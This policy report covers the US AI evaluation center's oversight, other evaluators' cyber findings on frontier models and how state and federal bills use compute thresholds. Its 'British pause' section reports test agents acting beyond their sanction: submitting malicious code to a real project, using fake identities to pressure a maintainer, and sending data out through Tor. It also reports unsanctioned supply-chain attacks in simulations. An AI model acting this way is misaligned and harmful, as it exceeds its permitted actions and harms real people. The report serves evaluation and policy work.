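The August letters raised different issues. Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked how the administration assessed frontier models and limited access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). The letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) is addressed to six people, including Kratsios, Cairncross and three cabinet secretaries, but nobody from NIST. The senators evidently expected answers from the officials who direct the process rather than those who run the tests.

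Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick on 13 August about the center's lack of permanent leadership and the absence of published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The absence is odd because the Action Plan included a specific instruction for the center to publish such findings "as appropriate". Staff may have run out of time, or officials may have decided that publication was not appropriate.

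### Direction from the White House

The White House's involvement began well before its plan to move three of the center's senior officials became public in October. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the center. That would have been around April, when Burns was dismissed. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement is hard for outsiders to check because there may be no public record of who can approve or block a report.

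Those who fear political pressure can point to Cairncross, who helped order the halt in public reports and would supervise the center's senior officials under the October plan. The dismissal of Burns also suggests that the White House was willing to intervene over a director's former employer. Neither the halt nor the dismissal shows that anyone altered a finding, but together they show that political officials have influenced what the center releases and who runs it. Either kind of influence can bias the public record even if every score is accurate.

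The case for closer ties to the White House starts with the center's weakness inside the Commerce Department, where its tests seem to have had little effect on the June restrictions on Anthropic's models. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. Kratsios, the other official who would supervise them, had already told Congress that the center could use more resources.

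Both readings could be right. The center could gain influence over federal decisions while the public, including any state legislature setting its own threshold, learns less about the center's work.

Future events could help show which effect is stronger. If the center published a full report on an American model, including findings the developer disliked, that would be good evidence that it could still publish unwelcome results. A large increase in its budget would support the view that White House attention brings resources. Neither appears to have happened by early December 2026.

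## What other evaluators found

The center has published no full report on an American model since 2024, so most public evidence about the newest American models comes from other testers, including the British institute, private research groups and the developers.

### The British test of December 2026

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network has stronger security than "The Last Ones", the simulation on which the institute had tested Kimi K3. This time the designers planted no weak route, so a model had to find its own way through.

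Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute designed it with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and experts reviewed its security. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth run early. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though the institute noted that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped.

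The median cost of a successful attack was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At $168 each, 12 runs would cost about $2,000, which even the center could easily afford. The institute took five months to build the network.

A setup error made the task easier than the institute had intended by giving the models too much initial access to the company's internal systems. They had no login credentials, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from inside, and weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

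The network also had automated defenses but no security staff to notice an attack and respond. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. But the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks.

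Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%. That figure applies only to Zero Energy, the one network the institute tested. NIST's distinction between accuracy on a particular test and accuracy on all similar tasks matters here because more runs on Zero Energy would provide almost no evidence about the success rate on another network.

The center does not appear to have published a comparable finding on either Astra model. Its latest published hacking scores for American models date from July and cover older systems, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Federal agencies may have tested the Astra models under the classified process, but state legislators have to rely on a British government account of what the models can do.

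### A second opinion on the same model

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its test suites, FrontierCyber, requires models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Another, CyScenarioBench, requires them to plan and complete a full attack. The table sets the scores in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* beside the British result:

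| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (UK AISI) | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Both testers found a large improvement, but it looks sudden on Zero Energy and steadier in Irregular's results. The format of the tests may explain much of this difference. If a model must complete all 30 steps of an attack and succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will finish about 4% of its attacks (0.9^30). At 99% per step, it will finish about 74%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore turn near-certain failure into frequent success on a long task. A legislature that wants early warning should also ask for scores on partial progress, since a pass-or-fail result may stay at zero until shortly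 before the model becomes dangerous.

Irregular's difficulty labels are also a poor guide to which challenges were difficult for the models. GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on Easy, Medium and Hard. NIST found a similar problem with the labels in GPQA-Diamond.

### The British pause

In the summer of 2026, UK AISI had to halt some of its work because agents in one of its tests had begun acting against real people. Its *Incident Report* describes how staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old simulated network with a new one. Staff gave the agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

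On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. The institute found no resulting harm, but said the outcome had depended on human vigilance in several cases.

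Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. UK AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In that article, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the lessons for the future "good". UK AISI's pause in its riskiest tests seems to have lasted until October. On 1 October it published an update on its new security measures and the remaining work.

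It continued to publish other research, reporting on 28 September that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This is evidence about what a model tends to do without being asked, which a test of its maximum hacking ability would not reveal.

A two-month pause is twice as long as the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for government access. A statute that required a government test before a model's release would need to specify what happens when the tester has to stop. It could let the developer release the model once the deadline passed, or it could require the developer to wait or hire another approved tester. The first rule would let dangerous models through, while the second could delay a harmless model because of a fault in a government laboratory.

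The institute ran Zero Energy without internet access. It is also building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and finer controls on network traffic. CAISI's limits on internet access, which it introduced to prevent cheating, probably reduce the risk of a similar incident. But CAISI is short of the staff and money it would need to build live monitoring.

Private testers have the same problem. CyberScoop reported that on 29 July, a day after the British discovery, a configuration error let OpenAI models that Irregular was testing reach the internet, where they exploited a real website. OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing, including requests to give its models internet access. Such a review may be sensible, but it also gives a developer more influence over the conditions of tests meant to be independent.

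### What independent groups publish

METR, a nonprofit that supplies test material to CAISI, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its researchers record how long skilled people take on each task, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds with a given reliability, such as 50%. They call this length the model's time horizon. Legislators may find it easier to interpret than a score of 800 on CAISI's scale because it is measured in hours of human work.

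UK AISI compared its own hacking results with METR's results on software tasks, and noted that METR's imply the time horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 UK AISI put the doubling time for hacking at 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and later models then exceeded that trend.

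Suppose models can reliably complete two-hour hacking tasks today, and a legislature wants new duties to begin when they can complete eight-hour tasks, which is two doublings away. The legislature has 16 months to prepare if the doubling time is 8 months, but just over 9 if it is 4.7 months. METR and the British institute used different tasks and still arrived at similar recent rates, which makes the faster rate more credible. But both estimates depend on how long the tasks take people, and a model may quickly finish a task that takes people a long time.

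Epoch AI publishes something else that the center's reports lack, estimates of how much compute developers used to train particular models. When a developer doesn't disclose the figure, researchers can estimate it from the hardware:

training operations ≈ number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds of training.

A cluster of 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second would perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations in 60 days at 40% of capacity, just over the reporting threshold in President Biden's order. At 35% of capacity, the total would be about 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold. An outsider usually has to guess the share of capacity, so such an estimate can show that a model is far above or below a compute threshold but can't settle a close case. Legislators can also use these estimates to check whether a proposed threshold would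 cover the models they have in mind.

Independent groups can also publish their methods and data for critics to examine without a White House official's approval. But they have no right to classified information. A nonprofit can ask a retired weapons scientist to review its questions, but it can't check them against secret weapon designs. Like the center, private groups also depend on developers for access to unreleased models and versions with reduced safeguards.

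### The ratings developers give themselves

Developers also grade their own models. OpenAI's internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a top level for hacking called "Critical". A model can reach it in either of two ways, according to OpenAI:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
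- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

OpenAI decides which level applies. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below Critical. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, it said it could not rule out the Critical level. According to Thesis9, OpenAI stated in a November system card that both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, met the Critical threshold.

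The British institute said its results supported the Critical rating, particularly the second criterion. This is the clearest public case of a government test confirming a developer's rating. The institute built the network and OpenAI did not choose the task, but OpenAI supplied the models with their hacking safeguards disabled.

There is less evidence on the first criterion. Irregular's FrontierCyber comes closer to testing it because its targets are real systems, but GPT-6 Astra solved only 39% of the Hard challenges and none of the Elite ones. This does not contradict OpenAI's rating, since meeting either criterion is enough. The institute did not test GPT-6.2 Sol on Zero Energy, so its result does not confirm that model's rating.

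A high rating is easier to confirm than a low one, because one convincing success can be enough. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are consistent with its lower rating but do not prove it, for the reason the institute gave. Since developers also gain more from a rating that is too low than from one that is too high, government testers should spend more effort on models whose developers say they fall just below a threshold.

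No government test appears to have publicly contradicted a developer's rating, but this is weak evidence that the ratings are accurate because the center publishes little about American models. The public doesn't know whether the NSA has designated the models OpenAI rates Critical as covered frontier models.

Developers' ratings are hard to compare because they use different scales, such as Anthropic's safety levels and Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels". In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its first statement on Astra. Both companies treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, but either could have changed its policy or read the evidence differently without anyone's permission.

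The company also decides how to act on a rating. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users. OpenAI reports that in its own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts, which could stop such an attacker sooner, but outsiders have no comparable figures on how often it does.

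### What only the center can supply

A US lawmaker can get a good deal of evidence without the center. The British institute has better public evidence on the hacking abilities of the newest American models, METR's time horizons show the pace of progress more clearly, and Epoch AI has the compute estimates. The center's most distinctive public results are its broad comparisons of Chinese and American models, especially on private tests such as PortBench and HijackEval.

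CAISI's unpublished evaluations are probably more valuable than its published ones, because it can draw on other federal agencies' classified knowledge. Britain's AI Security Institute has its own links to security agencies, but it can't tell Congress what American agencies know. Developers can't either, and they see results for their own models but not for their rivals'.

Congress also has powers over the center that it lacks over the other evaluators. A committee can question the center's officials in a closed hearing, request its evaluations, and pay for a particular test to be repeated each year. The British institute answers to another government, and developers can withhold models from it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1. A committee could begin by asking whether the center has tested GPT-6.2 Astra and whether its results agree with the British institute's.

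## Where the evidence enters laws and bills

There is no public sign that any American lawmaker or agency has set or revised a legal threshold based on the center's evidence. President Biden used the most common threshold, 10^26 operations, in his order of October 2023, a month before the Commerce Department created the center as US AISI. California's legislators chose the same figure in 2025. The center's tests may have influenced the NSA's classified cyber threshold, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

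A California review due by 1 January 2027 is the first formal chance for the center's findings to change a threshold. New York's law takes effect on that date, and several bills in Congress would create other ways to use the findings.

### California's yearly review

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, but the heavier ones apply to a "large frontier developer", a company whose annual revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

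Each year the state's Department of Technology must "assess recent evidence and developments" and recommend "whether and how to update" these definitions. The center's reports are clearly evidence of this kind. The department has to take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and governments
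- whether people can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that the law will cover them
- how complicated it is to work out who is covered
- whether anyone besides the developer can verify the answer

None of the five factors is about what a model can do. The department may still consider test results as "recent evidence", but the last three factors favor a number that developers can predict and easily calculate, and that others can check. A score on a finished model comes too late to meet the third factor, predictability.

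The purpose of the review also limits how the department can use the center's findings. The department must try to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which depends on how advanced a model is compared with others rather than how dangerous it is. If the leading companies all trained their models with 10^27 operations, the department would have a reason to recommend a higher threshold, even if models at 10^26 could still help someone attack a power grid. In their own findings, the legislators wrote that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

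CAISI's estimates of how far one model lags behind another are very well suited to a legal test based on how models rank against each other. Its findings on hacking or chemistry concern how dangerous a model is. The department can describe that danger to the Legislature but has no instruction to include it in the definition.

The department can only advise, so the Legislature would have to amend the statute to change the number. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the best American models gained about 57 points a month on the center's scale, or roughly 690 points a year. Each 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task, so at that pace the leading models' odds would be more than 40 times as high by the time the new number applied (3^(690/200) ≈ 44).

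Federal action could influence the review more than any test report. The department must align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53, but no such definition exists yet. The NSA's threshold comes from an executive order, and because it is secret, the department could hardly copy it into a definition that outsiders are supposed to be able to verify.

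### Routes that leave California's number alone

The center's work can also affect developers' obligations without changing the threshold. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it defines and assesses dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators and incorporates national standards. The company chooses its own capability thresholds but must then follow them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

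Suppose a company wrote in its framework that it would send every new model to CAISI and add safeguards if the model scored above 50% on a particular hacking test. CAISI's result would have legal consequences in California, although no legislator had chosen the test or the score. The company could drop the commitment by changing its framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. That makes the commitment weak, although breaking it openly would still embarrass the company.

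Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model and disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The statute does not expressly require them to name the evaluators, so they can still refer vaguely to "a partner", as some system cards do. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could still find a test result that the public never saw.

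Evaluation evidence can also enter, less obviously, through the definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

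For uplift trials under SB 53, the most relevant comparison is therefore with a search engine, textbooks and other sources that don't rely on such models, rather than with an older chatbot. The center's final guidance on uplift could help developers and state officials design that comparison.

### New York's rulemaking power

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that the original bill put duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

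New York's final act closely follows California's. The two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's compute threshold is almost certainly 10^26 as well, since legislators aligned other key definitions.

New York differs in giving rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The office may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad. But an agency with power to implement a statute normally cannot replace a number that legislators wrote into it, and a developer could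 challenge a rule that did so in court.

The office could more safely use the center's methods. For example, it could require a developer that cites an outside test to report the details that system cards now leave out, borrowing the wording from NIST's guidance on benchmarks. Such rules can take months rather than a full legislative cycle, and they would improve the evidence before anyone used it to argue about a threshold.

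New York's office may approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. California's Office of Emergency Services may do the same if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California could accept the incident practices that the center issued with the NSA and CISA in October 2026 only if they met that equivalence requirement.

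### The FRONTIER Act

In Washington, CAISI came close to getting a central role and then lost it. In June 2026, a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have formally established CAISI within the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. CAISI would have licensed private "independent verification organizations" to audit developers, and developers would have reported accidents to CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

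The next version, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, did not mention CAISI and gave nearly all the duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the June draft had authorized $100 million a year and special pay for technical experts, while the July bill did little more than define the under secretary's position. It also notes that Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, has left.

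The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has the most detailed clause on revising a threshold. It starts from 10^26 operations and adds two levels based on revenue and AI spending. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Only very large developers face assessments by the licensed verifiers, so for the strictest duties a company's spending matters more than the exact compute threshold.

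The under secretary would review the compute and money thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. The aim is to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others. Capability evidence fits this aim better than California's, because this aim concerns danger directly. But the under secretary could only "increase" the thresholds.

That restriction conflicts with one factor the under secretary would have to consider, advances in training efficiency. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today and better methods halve that next year, the threshold would have to fall to 5 × 10^25 to keep covering models of that ability. The under secretary could only keep it at 10^26 or raise it, and either choice would leave the new model uncovered. A report from the center showing that models below the threshold had become dangerous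 would be a good reason not to raise it, but the under secretary still could not lower it.

The bill's spending requirements already do much to protect small companies from an agency that keeps expanding its reach. Supporters could cite that protection as a reason for thresholds that only rise, but a company that has spent less than $1 billion on AI development would avoid the large developer's duties even if the compute threshold fell.

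Any increase would also require public notice and comment and could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. With reviews two years apart, an error could last about two and a half years before a correction took effect, and longer if the rulemaking was slow.

The center's methods could still enter through the rules for verifiers. An applicant for a license would have to submit the benchmarks and methods it planned to use and a plan for updating them. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, considering best practices, and could revoke a license if new technology made a verifier's methods obsolete. NIST's statistical guidance would help in writing the minimum requirements. The text also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports, which could give state officials evidence they cannot get from the center.

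LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Lori Trahan has since issued a revised version, so the details above may have changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision still relies on verification organizations, contains no binding federal safety standards and lets the government block dangerous models. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the revision.

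### MONITOR, SAFE and Anthropic's draft

| Proposal | Who would evaluate | Who could stop a release | Known role for the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | The government | None in the July text |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A new regulator, by withholding approval | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Could limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight |
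| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators | A court, if the government proved its case | None reported |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a model's release could depend on a test result. Private organizations would do the evaluations. A market for such work may develop even without the bill because, according to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

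The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the four proposals known to give CAISI substantial power. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the Act's outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. CAISI could also make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities".

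A limit of that kind is a capability threshold that moves with time, and CAISI already has a scale for measuring it. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the scores of both V4 and GPT-5.5 a 95% margin of 28 points. If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin on the difference between them is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points. A month's growth at the recent pace would be 57 points, give or take 40, which is too uncertain for enforcing a monthly limit. Six months' growth would be about 345 points with the same margin, so CAISI could show with reasonable confidence that a developer had broken a six-month limit of 300 points, but not one of 320.

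If six developers each produced four major models a year, and the center tested each model before internal use and again before release, it would have to do 48 evaluations a year. If each took 22 days, as GLM-5.2's did, three teams would have to work almost without a break, leaving no time for uplift trials. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which would give the center time to hire, but Hashim and colleagues consider this a serious delay given how fast AI is advancing.

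*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that commenters found a similar problem in a proposal to require CAISI testing before release. CAISI could not have blocked a model, and developers could have gone ahead if it missed its deadline, so the requirement would have bound developers "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". SAFE is stronger because it lets the Commerce Secretary block releases, but the secretary would still need the test results in time.

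Politico published a leaked copy of Anthropic's draft on 16 October. According to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit the models to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. The Next Web reported that the evaluators would not need a license, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

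The center's evidence would be much more useful under a law that required proof of a dangerous capability than under one that required proof of imminent harm. Its tests can show that a model is able to break into a simulated company network, but not that anybody is about to use the model in that way. If the law required imminent harm, a court might accept the finding and still rule against the government.

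Hashim and colleagues do not explain how MONITOR or SAFE defines a covered model or who could revise the definition. Legislators comparing the bills should check both, because even an excellent testing program will miss any model the definition leaves out.

Congress could also strengthen CAISI without creating a legal threshold. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell planned to reintroduce in February 2026, would authorize CAISI to develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). This would give CAISI's findings a firmer legal basis, but they would not automatically affect which models a law covers.

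### Should the 10^26 threshold move?

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good test case for California's department because the center published a full capability result for it. The comparison also requires the model's training compute, which is usually calculated as six operations per parameter per token. Many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token, so the formula should count only these "active" parameters.

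CAISI's evaluation gives neither V4's active parameters nor its training tokens, and a real review would take both numbers from DeepSeek's technical report. As an illustration, suppose a model of V4's ability had 1.5 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion were active, and trained on 30 trillion tokens. Its training compute would be

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24,

or 9% of the legal threshold. Someone who mistakenly used all 1.5 trillion parameters would get 2.7 × 10^26 and conclude that the law covered the model. The statute counts operations, so the active parameters are the right ones to use.

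The conclusion would survive fairly large errors in these figures. A model has to use about 11 times as much compute as in the example to reach 10^26:

| Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 50 billion | 333 trillion |
| 100 billion | 167 trillion |
| 200 billion | 83 trillion |
| 500 billion | 33 trillion |

V4's price is weak evidence that its active parameter count is modest, since a model with more active parameters costs more to run. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. The evidence is weak because a company can sell below cost.

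The formula covers only the main training run. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, which can use a lot of compute because the model writes many attempts at each problem. In the example, reinforcement learning would need ten times as much compute as the original run to bring the model over the threshold. The statute is less clear about whether to count the compute used to generate training data with another model, or to train that other model. If a small model learned from a powerful one's answers, counting only the small model's own training could greatly understate the compute behind its abilities.

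CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5. If V4's compute was around 9 × 10^24, this one example would show that a developer can reach GPT-5's general level with less than a tenth of the legal threshold of 10^26. Nobody could then defend the threshold by claiming that every model below it is weaker than GPT-5.

It would not prove that compute has stopped being useful for sorting models, because among models trained in the same year with similar methods, those that used more compute might still be consistently more capable. To check, the department would need compute figures for the American models in the center's reports, which their developers often keep secret. Outside estimates like Epoch AI's could help, though they also contain errors.

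The pair also would not show that V4 is dangerous enough to regulate. The center did not measure whether V4 could give expert-level help with a weapon, which is closer to what SB 53 is about than an overall score is.

The department would also need to know which other models a lower threshold would cover. Suppose it had compute figures and test results for 40 models and judged ten of them dangerous. A threshold of 10^26 might cover seven of the dangerous models and eight harmless ones, while 5 × 10^24 might cover all ten dangerous models and 20 harmless ones. Legislators would have to decide whether catching three more dangerous models was worth regulating 12 more harmless ones. They can't get those counts from V4 alone.

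The wording of California's review makes a lower threshold even harder to justify. The definition is supposed to follow models at the frontier, and the center's main finding was that V4 was eight months behind the frontier. If the wording is read literally, the best available evidence on V4 is a reason to leave it out. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could not lower the threshold. If legislators want to cover capable models that use little compute, they will probably have to write a new provision.

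Even then, a lower number might have a limited effect on DeepSeek. It would face SB 53's heavier duties only if its revenue exceeded $500 million, and anyone can already download V4's weights.

The evidence gives a reason to be careful about raising the threshold. If a developer can match GPT-5 with 9 × 10^24 operations, a model trained with the same methods and 10^26 operations would probably be stronger than GPT-5. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would exempt that model. For now, it would be sensible to leave the threshold at 10^26 and ask developers for the compute figures needed to make a better decision.

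### Could capability tests replace the compute threshold?

The V4 example supports a more radical proposal. If compute is becoming a worse guide to ability, legislators could drop it as a criterion and cover any model that scores above a certain level on a good test. This law would cover an efficient, capable model from a small company but not a model that used a lot of compute to little effect.

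The usual reply is that developers need to know before training whether a law will cover them. California's legislators took this seriously enough to make it one of the five factors in the yearly review. How strong the reply is depends on the duty:

| Duty under SB 53 | When it matters | Could a test of the finished model decide who has it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect unreleased weights from theft | During training and afterward | No, the weights may already be stolen |
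| Report critical safety incidents | From training onward | Only for later incidents |
| Assess the risks of internal use | When employees start using the model | Yes, if the test comes first |
| Publish a transparency report | By the day of release | Yes |

The reply is convincing for security during training and for early incidents, but much weaker for transparency reports, because a developer can write those after seeing the test results.

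Legislators have also accepted that some developers will learn late that a law covers them. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a company that newly qualifies as a large frontier developer has 90 days to publish its framework. A law could give the same grace period to a company whose model crossed a capability threshold. This would address the complaint that a company would be breaking the law the moment it received a high score, though it would not help with weights stolen during training.

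Compute thresholds are also less predictable than their defenders suggest. A developer might plan a training run of 8.5 × 10^25 operations, expecting to stay below the threshold, and then add reinforcement learning six months later that uses another 2 × 10^25. That brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, so the law now covers a model whose original training finished months earlier. The developer could have planned for this, but a company that knows its last model scored just under a capability threshold could also plan for crossing it.

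Whether compute or capability is easier to verify depends on how a company releases its model. An outsider usually has to estimate a closed model's compute from its hardware, and needs the developer's help to test the model without safeguards. An outsider can test an open-weight model directly, but still cannot determine its training compute from the weights alone, because they show the parameter count but not the number of training tokens or the amount of later training. California's preference for definitions that others can verify therefore somewhat supports capability tests for open-weight models, even though its preference for early answers favors compute.

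A law based on capability would probably still need compute as a first screen, because CAISI could not test the thousands of downloadable models on its present budget.

These arguments support using both kinds of threshold, with compute determining the duties during training and capability determining the duties at release. But the capability threshold should also cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, or it will miss efficient models like the one in the example. Tips from researchers, high scores on public benchmarks and widespread downloads could help an agency decide which of these smaller models to test first.
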